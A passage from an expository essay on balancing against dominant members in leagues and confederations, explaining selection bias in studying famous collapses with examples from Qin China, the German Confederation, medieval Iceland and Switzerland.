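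Separating single attempts at domination from long-run outcomes resolves some of the disagreement. In China, six attempts failed before Qin's succeeded. If each attempt had a one in seven chance of success, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one of ten succeeded. Balancing could therefore work in most cases and still fail eventually. An empire may also last for centuries, so counting the decades in which one state dominated can show frequent dominance even where most attempts failed. A group that has restrained several growing members has evidence that it can do so, but not that it always will.

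### The bias in choosing famous failures

Historians know the Delian League and the German Confederation well partly because of how they ended. A group that stopped a growing member early and quietly may have left little record of any danger. Suppose 100 groups each have a member who is growing stronger. In 80, the others restrain that member before there is a crisis. The other 20 reach a crisis, and 15 of those collapse. A historian who knows only about the 20 crises would conclude that 75 percent of such groups collapse, when the true figure is 15 percent.

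The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75 percent) ended in war. The list would not include a state that others stopped before it became a major power, so this rate does not apply to growing states in general.

Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify causes. Members quarrelled among themselves in all four collapses described here, but that doesn't show that quarrelling caused them. If 90 percent of all groups quarrelled, including those that survived, four groups chosen at random would all have quarrelled 66 percent of the time. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward similarly object that research on war tends to study wars without comparing them with periods of peace.

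Comparing different moments in the same group avoids part of this problem. Prussia backed down in 1850 but not in 1866, under the same federal rules, so those rules alone cannot explain the difference. The Icelandic chieftains stopped Sturla in 1238 but did not prevent another man from taking his place. These comparisons hold many things constant, but they still come from groups that eventually failed.

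Møller's *Online Appendix to "Reading History Forward"* discusses the problems of working backwards from a known outcome and the benefits of a more forward-looking approach. For this question, a researcher could list every league and federation that existed in 1815 and follow each one forward. The list would include the German Confederation and Switzerland, whose assembly voted in 1847 to dissolve a separate alliance of seven cantons and defeated it within a month of fighting. Those cantons were much weaker than the rest of the country, so they were an easier target than Prussia was for the other German states. A full list would show how often a group faced a member as strong as Prussia, and how often it acted while that member was still as weak as the seven cantons.
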